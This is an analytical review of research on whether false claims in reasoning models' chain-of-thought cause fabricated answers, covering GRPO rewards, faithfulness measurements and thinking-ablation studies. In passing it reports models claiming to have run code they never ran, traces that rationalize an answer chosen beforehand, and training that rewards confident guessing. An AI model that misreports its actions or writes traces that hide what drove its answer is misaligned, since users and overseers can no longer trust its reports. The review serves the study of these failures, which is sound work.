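# Do false statements in a model's reasoning cause fabricated answers? The causal tests

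## The claim under test and its rivals

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long stretch of text before it answers. This text is the reasoning trace, also called the "chain of thought" or "thinking". The final answer is the text that follows the trace and reaches the user. The practice grew out of a 2022 finding, reported in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that language models did better on simple logic and maths problems when asked to "think step by step". Since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, developers have trained models to produce such text without being asked. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic withhold their models' raw traces from the public, which is one reason outside researchers mostly experiment on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

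Reasoning models still fabricate, meaning that they present unsupported claims as fact. Often they give a wrong date or name. Sometimes they claim to have done something they haven't, such as running code, as testers reported of OpenAI's o3 model. One possible explanation is the way developers train these models. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) reviewed by hand 200 questions that the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. They attributed most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps, and suspected that the training reward was at fault because it depended only on the final answer.

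### What the reward grades

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a grader scores them, and training updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Under an outcome-only reward, the grader ignores the reasoning trace and gives a score of 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise.

Developers commonly turn such scores into updates with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question the model samples a group of G responses, and the grader gives each one a reward R. Response number i then receives an "advantage", which measures how far it beat the group's average:

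A_i = (R_i − mean of R_1 … R_G) / (standard deviation of R_1 … R_G)

The update uses the same advantage for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, including the trace. A positive advantage raises the probability of each token, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose the question is which river flows through Vienna, and the model samples four responses. The first correctly places Vienna in Austria and answers the Danube. The second reasons that "Vienna is the capital of Hungary, and the Danube flows through Hungary's capital", and also answers the Danube. The other two answer the Rhine, though one of them also began by placing Vienna in Austria. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO therefore reinforces the false sentence about Hungary as strongly as the true sentence in the first response, and it penalizes that same true sentence in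 the response that answered the Rhine. If the Hungary response had been the only right one of the four, its advantage would have been 1.73, because GRPO reinforces all the text before a right answer more strongly when right answers are rarer.

This also happens with real traces. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes a check on two open reasoning models that keeps the first 90% of a trace, has the model continue from there again, and grades the new answer. Some traces that had led to right answers now led to wrong ones, and short traces were less reliable. A substantial fraction of the traces that had led to wrong answers had been on a path to the correct solution.

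"Unpunished" is still too strong as a description of the average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a theorem that cuts the other way. Let p be the share of a model's traces on some question that are sound, α the chance of a right answer after a sound trace, β the chance after an unsound one, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group the expected advantage of an unsound trace approaches −p(α − β)/σ, which is negative whenever α exceeds β. With half the traces sound, α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, it comes to about −0.41, a real penalty. Raise β to 0.78 and it shrinks to about −0.02. (The proof uses a simplified version of the GRPO update and treats each trace as sound or unsound as a whole.)

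An outcome-only reward already discourages the false statements that usually accompany wrong answers. The rest are about as common in right responses as in wrong ones, so the hypothesis needs a further argument to explain why they would produce fabricated answers.

### True, grounded and causally faithful

The claim under test concerns traces that contain false statements. Truth is easy to confuse with two other properties, groundedness and causal faithfulness, partly because researchers use the word "faithful" for both. A statement is grounded if the document supplied with the question supports it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, that a true statement from outside the document can be ungrounded. A trace is causally faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer, which it may not do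 even if every line is true.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gives the best-known measurement of causal faithfulness. Researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions, kept the cases where the model demonstrably used it, and counted how often the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. A trace that omits the hint may still influence the answer, and a false sentence in it may still cause a wrong one. Testing this requires changing the sentence and checking whether the answer changes.

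### Two hypotheses in one sentence

"Unpunished false statements in the trace cause fabricated answers" can mean two quite different things, and each needs its own experiment.

Direct carry-over happens within a single response: a false statement in the trace makes the answer false. For one fixed model and one question, its size is

P(false answer | trace set to contain a false claim) − P(false answer | trace set to be clean)

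"Set to" means that an experimenter adds or removes the false claim and leaves the rest of the trace unchanged. If 60 of 100 answers are false with the claim in the trace and 35 of 100 are false without it, carry-over is 25 percentage points.

A learned habit is a lasting change in the model. Months of training in which false trace statements cost nothing might teach it to assert things without support in general, so that it fabricates in its answers whatever the trace at hand contains. Measuring this takes two models that start from the same parameters and differ only in the reward. Both then answer after the same trace t:

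P(false answer | t, model trained with outcome-only reward) − P(false answer | t, model trained with a penalty on false trace statements)

Editing a trace can reveal only the carry-over. The edit doesn't change the model's parameters, so any habit stored in them affects the answers after both versions equally and cancels out when the two rates of false answers are compared. For example, a model might answer falsely 50% of the time after a false trace and 45% after a clean one, while a sister model trained with the penalty does so 20% and 15% of the time. An editing experiment would measure 5 points of carry-over in each model but would not detect the habit that accounts for the 30-point difference between them.

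Retraining with the penalty and counting fabrications doesn't isolate the habit either. Say the penalty cuts the share of traces with a false claim from 40% to 10%, and carry-over is 25 points. False answers then fall by 7.5 points through cleaner traces alone, with no habit involved. Hence the shared trace in the second formula. (Both formulas count false answers, which are easier to grade than fabrications. A lucky invention that happens to be true slips through.)

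There is some evidence for a first step from reward to habit. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on knowledge questions with GRPO and found a false fact in roughly 25 to 55% of trace sentences. They collected false facts from rewarded responses and tested whether later versions of the model recalled them. Recall rose by 4.83 points on average, against 0.17 for false facts from questions outside the training set. Whether the trace later retracted the false fact made almost no difference. So false statements in rewarded responses do affect what the model stores in its parameters, but these results don't establish that it forms a habit of fabricating. Atmakuru and Goyal measured recall mainly with multiple-choice questions, and they warn that a model that picks a false option may not produce it in a free answer.

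### Three rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is that the model lacks the fact needed to answer a hard question, which leads to both a shaky trace and a false answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts the model never stored from facts it stored but cannot readily recall. If the fact is stored, the trace can help the model recall it. For example, a model asked where the band Oasis played their first show might give the same wrong answer eight times out of eight without thinking. With thinking, it may recall that the band formed in Manchester and work its way to the right club.

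Another rival explanation also attributes fabricated answers to the reward, but to how it grades answers. A right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, and an abstention has none. GRPO strengthens the incentive to guess, because an abstention receives a negative advantage whenever any other response in its group is right. A model trained under this grading learns to guess with confidence, and it would do so even if its reasoning traces contained no false statements or it had no trace at all.

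The remaining rival is that the model settles on an answer first and then writes a trace to fit it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for this in five small instruction-tuned models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations at the last token before the reasoning began. On most tasks the probe predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). It did worse on logical deduction, where models work out more of the answer in the trace. They then pushed the activations towards the wrong answer. In many of the cases where the answer flipped, the model produced a false premise that supported it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, so the push towards a wrong answer came before the false statement.

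It is less clear how far this extends to reasoning models. In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried, they could partly decode the answer in advance but had little success in changing it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with a different choice, whether to call an external tool. They could sometimes decode that choice before the first token of the trace, and steering flipped it in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. When the choice flipped, the trace often contained a rationalization of the new one.

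In their pure forms the explanations predict different results when an experimenter cleans the trace, removes it, or penalizes false trace statements in training:

| Explanation | Clean the trace | Remove the trace | Penalize false trace statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct carry-over | Fewer false answers | Errors that came from the trace vanish, and so does any help it gave | Fewer false answers, because fewer traces contain false claims |
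| Learned habit | No change | No change | Fewer false answers, even after the same fixed trace |
| Missing knowledge | No change, unless the correction gives the answer away | No change if the fact was never stored; more false answers if thinking helped recall | Little change |
| Reward for guessing | No change | No change | No change while an abstention still earns 0 |
| Answer first | No change | No change | Cleaner traces, same answers |

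Real models will mix these accounts. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning trace with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, much as the answer-first account predicts. But when they substituted a misleading trace on an anachronism-spotting task, more than half of the answers changed in every model. Evidently a planted falsehood can change a model's answer even if the model had settled on one before reasoning. So showing that planted claims carry over into answers doesn't show that the model's own false statements came before its choice of answer.

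A learned habit and a reward for guessing are especially hard to distinguish because both come from the same training and are stored in the parameters, and trace editing cannot detect either. Each may reinforce the other. After a false fact had earned a reward, Atmakuru and Goyal's models became less likely to choose "None of the above" over it, by 7.23 points on average. Penalizing false statements in the trace could also teach a model to admit ignorance there and then abstain, which would reduce fabrication without showing which explanation was right.

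### Why association cannot decide

Wrong answers are more common after traces that contain false facts. In *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash was tested on a benchmark of short factual questions. It answered correctly 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in its trace was true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Every explanation in the table can produce such a gap, so the gap alone doesn't establish carry-over. Ignorance can produce it even if the trace has no effect on the answer.

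Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, once each. On the easy questions, 10% of traces contain a false claim and 10% of answers are false. On the hard ones, 70% of traces contain a false claim and 60% of answers are false. Within each set, answers are false equally often whether or not the trace contains a false claim, so carry-over is zero by construction. Yet across both sets, 43 of the 80 responses with a false claim in the trace end in a false answer (54%), compared with 27 of the 120 with a clean trace (22.5%). Difficulty is the confound here, meaning another difference between the two groups that could produce the same result by itself.

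Gekhman and colleagues saw this problem and also compared clean and false traces within the same question, where they still found a gap. This comparison controls for difficulty, but two samples from one model on one question still differ in more than the false sentence. In one of them, the model may have favoured a wrong answer from the start and then written false premises to match, so the answer-first account remains possible. Yu and colleagues object more generally that, because nobody inserted the false facts, the model's confidence or some other property of the trace may explain the gap.

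## Tracking false statements from trace to answer

The easiest way to look for carry-over is to observe the model's reasoning without changing it. Researchers sample many traces for the same question, check the claims in each, and see which traces end in wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues did this on a large scale in March 2026. Within a single question, the link they found between false claims and false answers looks much weaker than their headline figures suggest. An early wrong turn in the trace could also produce that link without any carry-over.

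### From raw traces to checked claims

Gekhman and colleagues took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a benchmark of hard factual questions with short answers, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow templates such as "Who is [X] married to?". Gemini-2.5-Flash answered every question 100 times, with thinking enabled and no web access. Each question needs that many samples to produce enough traces with false claims and enough without them.

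A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, extracted the factual claims from each trace. Its instructions excluded plans, bare names and remarks about the question, and required each claim to make sense on its own. Another pass dropped claims that only repeated the question.

The researchers next removed every claim that states the answer. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "The 10th King of Nepal was Jitari Malla" and the model then answers "Jitari Malla". Counting that sentence as a false claim would count one error twice, and the trace would seem to predict the answer perfectly. The researchers ran this filter once with the correct answer and once with the model's answer, keeping claims that mention either answer in another context.

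Methods that score reasoning traces can badly mislead if their scores depend on the final answer rather than the reasoning. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested methods that score sampled traces to predict whether an answer is wrong. They left the reasoning unchanged and either replaced the final answer with the correct one or deleted the step that announced it. One of the methods was RACE, introduced in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025). On graduate-level science questions answered by the model Gemma-3-27B, RACE had an AUC of 0.24 after the replacement, far worse than chance, and 0.59 after the deletion. Since the reasoning was the same in both cases, its scores must have depended largely on the answer.

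Gemini-2.5-Flash then checked each remaining claim separately, this time with web search. Gekhman and colleagues discarded traces that contained no claims or whose claims the search could not confirm or refute. They called a trace "clean" if all its claims were correct and "hallucinated" if at least one was incorrect.

These labels are imprecise. The verifier was told to mark a claim incorrect if it found no evidence either way, but as Yu and colleagues point out, a failed search doesn't establish that a claim is false. Gekhman and colleagues checked ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. With only ten "incorrect" verdicts checked, the error rate among such verdicts could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence). The extraction prompt also makes no exception for claims that the trace later retracts, so a trace that suggests a false date and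 then corrects it can still count as hallucinated.

The number of claims matters as well. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, 73% of traces with three claims will be clean, compared with 21% of traces with fifteen. A model that writes more when it is struggling will therefore fill the hallucinated group with its worst attempts, whatever the false claims do. (Length can also affect accuracy by itself, since Gekhman and colleagues found that even meaningless filler in place of the trace changes how often the model answers correctly.)

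### The size of the gap

| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after clean traces | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| Correct answers after hallucinated traces | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| Slope of the within-question line | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Expected accuracy, drawing from all traces | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Expected accuracy, only traces that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Expected accuracy, only traces whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

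The first two rows pool easy and hard questions. To control for difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues plotted each question as a point, with the share of correct answers after clean traces on the horizontal axis and the share after hallucinated traces on the vertical axis. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and left out those where both shares were 0% or both were 100%. If false claims made no difference, the true shares would lie on the diagonal, which has a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, and they concluded that a systematic gap exists even within questions.

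But a slope of about 0.85 can also appear when the gap is zero. Suppose that each question has one true rate of correct answers, p, which is the same after clean and hallucinated traces. Let p average 0.5 across questions, with a variance of 0.09. Nobody observes p directly. An estimate from n traces has an error variance of p(1 − p)/n, which averages 0.16/n under these assumptions, or 0.016 for ten traces. An ordinary least-squares line has a slope equal to the covariance of the two measured shares divided by the variance of the horizontal one. The errors on the two axes are independent, so the covariance stays at 0.09, while the horizontal variance grows to 0.106:

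expected slope = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.016) ≈ 0.85

The reason is that a question's score of 90% on ten clean traces is probably a little too high by chance. That error doesn't carry over to its hallucinated traces, so they score lower on average. Swapping the axes also gives 0.85, which by the same reading would mean that clean traces do worse.

Larger groups of traces weaken this effect. The expected slope is 0.92 with 20 clean traces per question and 0.97 with 50. The model produced 100 traces per question, so many groups must have been well above the minimum of ten, and noise alone may explain only part of the shortfall from 1. But leaving out the questions at 0% and 100% narrows the spread of true rates, which makes the noise matter more. If the variance of the true rates falls to 0.06, the expected slope is about 0.86 even with 20 clean traces.

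The meaning of the slopes also depends on how the line was fitted, but Gekhman and colleagues report neither the fitting method nor the intercept. If they forced the line through the origin, the expected slope with ten traces and no effect would be about 0.96, and noise would be a poor explanation for 0.84. If they left the intercept free, the slope is weak evidence for or against carry-over. For example, if false claims lowered the score on every question by 10 percentage points, the whole line would drop by 10 points but its slope would still be 0.85.

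A simple paired difference would settle whether there is a gap. For each question, this is the share of correct answers after clean traces minus the share after hallucinated ones, and the differences are averaged over all questions. Errors in the two shares add noise to this average but don't bias it. In the example above, with ten traces of each kind and 300 questions, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a gap of 5 points would stand out. The average should include the questions at 0% and 100%, because dropping cases with no difference inflates it.

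Gekhman and colleagues did not report that figure, but the last two rows of the table come close to it. They simulated a system that picks one trace per question at random, first from all traces, then from those that state facts, and then from those whose facts are all correct. Every average covers the same questions (975 on SimpleQA-Verified and 961 on EntityQuestions), so differences in question difficulty can't explain the gains. Of the 3.4 points gained on SimpleQA-Verified, 2.3 come from choosing traces that state facts. Requiring the facts to be correct adds 1.1 points there and 1.4 on EntityQuestions.

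These gains are smaller than the gap between clean and other traces because the wider pool already contains the clean ones. If half the pool is clean, the gain is half the gap, so the gap would be roughly 2 to 3 points. About 93% of the fact-stating traces would have to be clean for the gap on SimpleQA-Verified to be as large as the pooled 15 points. That seems unlikely, because the fact-stating traces' accuracy of 30.2% is much closer to that of hallucinated traces than to that of clean ones. The estimate is rough because the share of clean traces varies by question and the average includes questions the model never gets right. Still, most of the pooled gap appears to come from question difficulty.

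### Early wrong turns

Even if researchers measured the gap within questions precisely, something else in the trace might have produced both the false claim and the wrong answer.

All 100 traces on a question start from the same parameters and prompt, so the model's internal state is identical until sampling picks different words. A leaning that exists before the trace begins, such as the one Cox and colleagues decoded with their probes, is therefore the same in every sample. It can help explain why some questions have more false claims and more false answers than others, but not why two traces on the same question differ. That difference must have come from words the model had already written.

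This could happen when a model confuses one person or thing with another. Suppose a model is asked whom a little-known politician married, and early in the trace it mixes her up with a namesake. It then gives the wrong birthplace and the wrong husband. The false birthplace predicts the false answer, but correcting the birthplace would not correct the answer. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes errors of this sort. It compares Qwen3 models with thinking on and off and finds questions that they answer correctly without thinking and incorrectly with it. It proposes that the model often has the fact but is unsure of it, and that longer thinking amplifies the uncertainty and introduces mistaken entities.

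Zollicoffer and colleagues offer different evidence that uncertainty shows throughout a trace. Their scorer checks no facts. It measures surface features such as hedging words, irregular step lengths and how much the vocabulary differs across ten sampled traces. On the science questions where RACE did badly, this scorer had an AUC of 0.74 under both interventions, though it did no better than chance in a few other combinations of model and benchmark. If style alone can predict wrong answers, a false claim may also be a symptom of the model's difficulty with a question. However, the scorer compares different questions, so its results don't show that these features distinguish two traces on the same question.

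An early guess at the answer could have the same effect as confusion. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines wrong answers to multiple-choice questions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about images. At five points in each trace, the researchers scored every option to see which one the model favoured. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was already the model's favourite by the midpoint and remained so. False claims in the second half of those traces came too late to cause the choice, although earlier ones could have.

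*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point in a trace where a model settles on its final answer. Almost all the traces it studies begin without a clear guess. The steps before that point appear to contribute to the answer, while the later ones seem to have no causal influence on it. An audit should therefore record whether a false claim came before or after that point. Gekhman and colleagues' labels don't record position, so a false premise that led to an answer counts the same as one written afterwards to justify it.

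A model that settles on an answer early doesn't always write a false trace. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gives an open-weight model a trick question: "The car wash is 100 metres away, so should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model often lists sensible considerations, and sometimes mentions where the car is, but its answer ignores them. Such a response would count as a clean trace with a wrong answer in an audit, which narrows the gap. Early guesses can therefore make carry-over look larger or smaller than it is. It is unclear how often they occur in plain factual recall, because most of this evidence comes from images, maths and logic puzzles.

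### Sorting wrong answers by hand

People can also read the traces and judge what went wrong, as Li and Ng did for their 200 questions from HaluEval-QA. In this test, the model sees two candidate answers and picks the factual one. They sorted DeepSeek-R1's errors into four causes. The most common was faulty reasoning steps, followed by correct reasoning with an answer that didn't match it. Another was what they call "overthinking", in which the trace reached material that led to the right answer but kept going and ended up wrong. The rest included incomplete outputs and answers that didn't match the reference's format.

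The second category is informative because carry-over can't explain a wrong answer after a correct trace. The first is much harder to interpret. Li and Ng assume the causal link when they define it as faulty reasoning "which naturally results in wrong answers". They also read only traces that ended in wrong answers. If 60% of those contain a faulty step, that means little without the rate for traces that ended in correct answers, which could be 10% or 55%. Li and Ng note that false claims sometimes precede correct answers.

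The choice of questions adds to the problem. Taking only cases where R1 failed and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded leaves out every question where thinking let R1 avoid V3's mistake. Overall, R1 scored 51.8% on this test and V3 scored 70.6%, while random guessing would score about 50%. Some of R1's wrong choices may therefore have been close to arbitrary, with traces that happened to favor the wrong answer. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, scored 29.6%, which is too far below chance for ignorance alone to easily explain. Unreadable or badly formatted answers may have lowered the scores of some reasoning models.

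A fairer version would mix traces that led to right and wrong answers, and ask several annotators to mark the errors without seeing the answers. Annotators who know that an answer is wrong will look for something to blame. The result would still be an association, but it would show whether faulty steps are more common before wrong answers.

### Following a single claim

Labeling whole traces doesn't show whether an answer depended on a false claim. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a small distilled version of R1 answered one question four times. Three of the answers mentioned New York City, but the reasoning differed between traces, and the traces contained unsupported claims that did not appear in the answers. Tracking a claim requires an annotator to mark which later steps depend on it.

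Yu and colleagues set out rules for tracking false statements from trace to answer. A false claim counts only if a later step relies on it, not if the trace merely repeats it or mentions and then discards it. In one of their worked cases, a model calculates the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29, when it is 1, and uses the wrong value in later products that lead to a wrong answer. In another, no later step uses the faulty one, and the answer is wrong because it contradicts valid earlier steps. An audit of whole traces would give both cases the same label. Two annotators applied the rules to 48 traces and agreed well on which steps reused an error (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less on which premises were unsupported (0.65).

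*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents ReasonDiag, an interactive tool that draws the steps of a trace as a graph and highlights the path from an error to the answer. In a case study, a doctoral student used it on a question that required several steps of research and traced the wrong answer mainly to factual errors. The student also found that the model had gathered useful facts about the candidates but dropped that line of reasoning without comparing them. Such case studies show how an error might lead to a wrong answer, but not how often this happens, and a dependency visible in the text need not match what the model computed.

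Atmakuru and Goyal also track individual claims, but through training rather than into the answer. The model became much more likely to produce a given false claim after the update that rewarded it, and memorization was generally strongest for claims from hard questions. But all these claims came from responses with correct answers, so the experiment can't measure whether false claims carry over into the answer.

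A more direct method is to stop a trace partway and let the model finish it many times. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) does this with puzzles that have several valid solutions. At each stopping point, the researchers count how many continuations reach the original response's answer. Half of the traces reached 90% agreement only after 40 to 80% of the reasoning, depending on the model and puzzle. Around the first step where the model tried out a value, agreement jumped by 11 points for gpt-oss-20b, 18 for an OLMo model and 44 for Qwen3-1.7B, in samples of about two dozen responses each.

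The same approach could isolate a false factual claim. Researchers could stop the trace just before the claim and sample several hundred continuations. Some will make the false claim, while others will state the true fact at the same point. Both groups start from the same text, so any earlier confusion or guess is the same in both, and which claim a continuation makes depends only on chance. A difference in the answers would then be due to what the model wrote from that point on. To attribute it to the claim itself, researchers would also have to hold the rest of that sentence fixed, because a continuation that gives a false birthplace may also name the wrong husband in the same sentence.

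## Removing or shortening the thinking

A blunter way to test whether false statements carry over from the reasoning into the answer is to remove some or all of the reasoning and count the false answers that remain. Researchers have run several versions of this test, mostly to learn whether thinking helps at all. The results are hard to use as evidence about carry-over, because cutting the reasoning also reduces how much the model computes and often changes how many questions it declines to answer.

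### Four versions of the test

The simplest version of the test uses a switch, since many recent models can answer with or without thinking. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes the switch in Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. To turn thinking off, the software writes an empty thinking block at the start of the response, and the model then answers directly. If carry-over is right, errors caused by false claims in the trace should disappear when thinking is off.

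Other experiments vary the length of the thinking. Some models accept an effort setting or a token budget. With open-weight models, researchers can also lengthen a trace by adding the word "Wait" where it would otherwise end. Longer traces usually contain more claims, so they are more likely to include a false one. If false claims carry over into answers, longer traces should therefore lead to more false answers.

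Researchers can also let the model finish its trace, cut it at a chosen point and force an immediate answer. This tests a more specific prediction, that false answers become more common when the cut moves from just before a false claim to just after it. If they are equally common at both points, the model would probably have answered falsely without the claim.

Finally, researchers can replace the trace with meaningless filler of the same length. This removes every claim without shortening the text before the answer. If carry-over occurs, the model should give fewer false answers after filler on questions where the original trace contained a false claim.

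Cutting the reasoning and replacing it with filler are both tests that predate reasoning models. Lanham and colleagues used them in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) on a model prompted to reason step by step. They were testing whether its traces were causally faithful, not whether the deleted text was false. Early studies found that filler had no effect, as Gekhman and colleagues recount, but models trained to reason behave differently.

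### Filler without facts

Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 20.6% with thinking off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%. Real traces, as noted earlier, averaged 27.9% and 56.9%. Filler with no facts in it therefore produced most of the gain from thinking, at least when the model had one try per question. With up to 100 tries, the model reached the right answer on more questions with real traces than with filler.

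This is probably because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the results. Even meaningless tokens therefore allow more computation before the answer. In one example, the model was asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the right year, with thinking on. In the trace, the model only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not run. With filler of the same length, it also answered 2018.

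The gain may also come from the model working better in thinking mode, for example because it saw more training examples in that mode. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues tried a single "Let me think." in thinking mode. Full-length filler consistently did better. The mode was the same and neither text contained any facts, so the extra length must have made the difference.

On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved with added filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. It is unclear whether the decline came from too much computation or just from strange input, since the model rarely processes one sentence repeated thousands of times.

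The content of a trace can help as well. Gekhman and colleagues turned thinking off and gave the model the same filtered lists of facts from their audit. The lists recovered most of the benefit of thinking over repeated tries and worked considerably better than filler of the same length.

Removing a trace therefore removes computation and useful facts along with any false claims. Suppose false claims add 6 percentage points to a model's rate of false answers, while the extra computation and useful facts together subtract 8. Switching thinking off would then raise the rate by 2 points, and there would seem to be no carry-over. Replacing the trace with filler keeps the computation but still removes the useful facts.

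These experiments also count only correct answers, so they don't distinguish wrong answers, which may be fabrications, from replies of "I don't know".

### Thinking on and off

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, report correct and wrong answers separately. They tested 14 reasoning models, without web access, on SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions. One of the other two, FRAMES, has questions that combine several facts, such as "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

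Six of the models could also run with little or no thinking. The table shows some of the results as percentages of all questions. The abstention rate is 100% minus the correct and wrong percentages, and the last column is wrong answers as a share of attempts.

| Model and questions | Thinking | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | Off | 3.8 | 77.1 | 19.1 | 95 |
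| | On | 3.3 | 30.0 | 66.7 | 90 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | Off | 4.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 | 92 |
| | On | 3.4 | 33.1 | 63.5 | 91 |
| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | Off | 8.3 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 89 |
| | On | 17.0 | 37.4 | 45.6 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | Off | 12.6 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 70 |
| | On | 22.4 | 48.1 | 29.5 | 68 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | Minimal | 14.6 | 10.4 | 75.0 | 42 |
| | Low effort | 64.9 | 15.4 | 19.7 | 19 |

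Switching thinking off more than doubled Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on SimpleQA, the opposite of what carry-over predicts. But this is weak evidence about the effect of claims in the trace, because the model also attempted 81% of the questions instead of 33%, and its attempts were nearly always wrong in either mode. If the thinking model had attempted 81% of the questions at its own error rate, it would have answered about 73% of all questions wrong, compared with 77% without thinking.

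Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the reverse pattern. Its wrong answers rose by 19 points with thinking on, but its error rate per attempt hardly changed, so the increase came mostly from attempting more questions rather than from carry-over.

Thinking makes models abstain more in some tests and less in others. It made the two Qwen3 models abstain more on SimpleQA, but *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that Qwen abstained slightly less on medical exam questions with thinking on. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found a larger effect. Its 300 questions are about features added to the video game Minecraft after the tested models' training data ended, so the right response was to admit ignorance. When the models had no access to documents, thinking significantly lowered the rate of such admissions in 8 of 13 models, by 14 points on average, and significantly raised it in none.

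Many of the lost admissions became denials that the feature existed. For example, when Qwen3-32B was thinking and had older game documents, it answered that copper horse armor, a real item, was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection. Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as a failure because the model has no grounds for it, but they report that the effect of thinking changes if denials count as abstentions. Researchers studying fabrication therefore have to decide how to count denials before they compare the modes.

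*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* also compares Qwen3 with thinking on and off, tracking individual questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Turning thinking on changed 11.7% of all Qwen3-8B's answers from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. Corrections outnumbered new errors at all five model sizes tested. In one of the new errors, the model correctly answered without thinking that Australia administers Christmas Island, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

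Carry-over would produce this pattern, but chance could account for many of the losses. A model picks its words partly at random, so two runs in the same mode also disagree. If Qwen3-8B had a 50% chance of answering correctly on 30% of the questions and always got the same result on the rest, a second run without thinking would also turn 7.5% of the answers from right to wrong. Running the non-thinking mode twice would show how much of the observed 7.5% is noise. The study also counts abstentions as wrong answers, so some of the losses may be cases where the model said it didn't know.

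Even turning thinking off is an imperfect way to remove a model's reasoning. Qwen3's developers trained the larger models on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples, and the smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones. An empty thinking block therefore removes the reasoning text and also triggers a separately trained way of answering. The model may also go on reasoning in the answer itself. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, with thinking off, wrote out explicit inferences in 1% of its responses to yes-or-no questions, 49% to multiple-choice questions, and nearly all to open-ended questions.

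### More thinking, more attempts

An invented example shows how abstention can mislead. With short thinking, a model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 30% of its attempts wrong, which makes 18 wrong answers. With long thinking, it attempts 90 and gets 25% wrong, which makes 22.5. Fabrications have gone up even though each attempt is more reliable:

share of all questions answered wrongly = share attempted × error rate per attempt

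Long thinking may even have helped a lot. Suppose it halved the error rate on the original 60 questions, to 15%, and the model got 45% of the 30 new ones wrong. That gives 9 + 13.5 = 22.5 wrong answers, and the whole increase comes from questions the model used to leave unanswered. Similarly, GPT-5's wrong answers on FRAMES in the table above rose from 10.4% to 15.4% of all questions, while its error rate per attempt fell by more than half.

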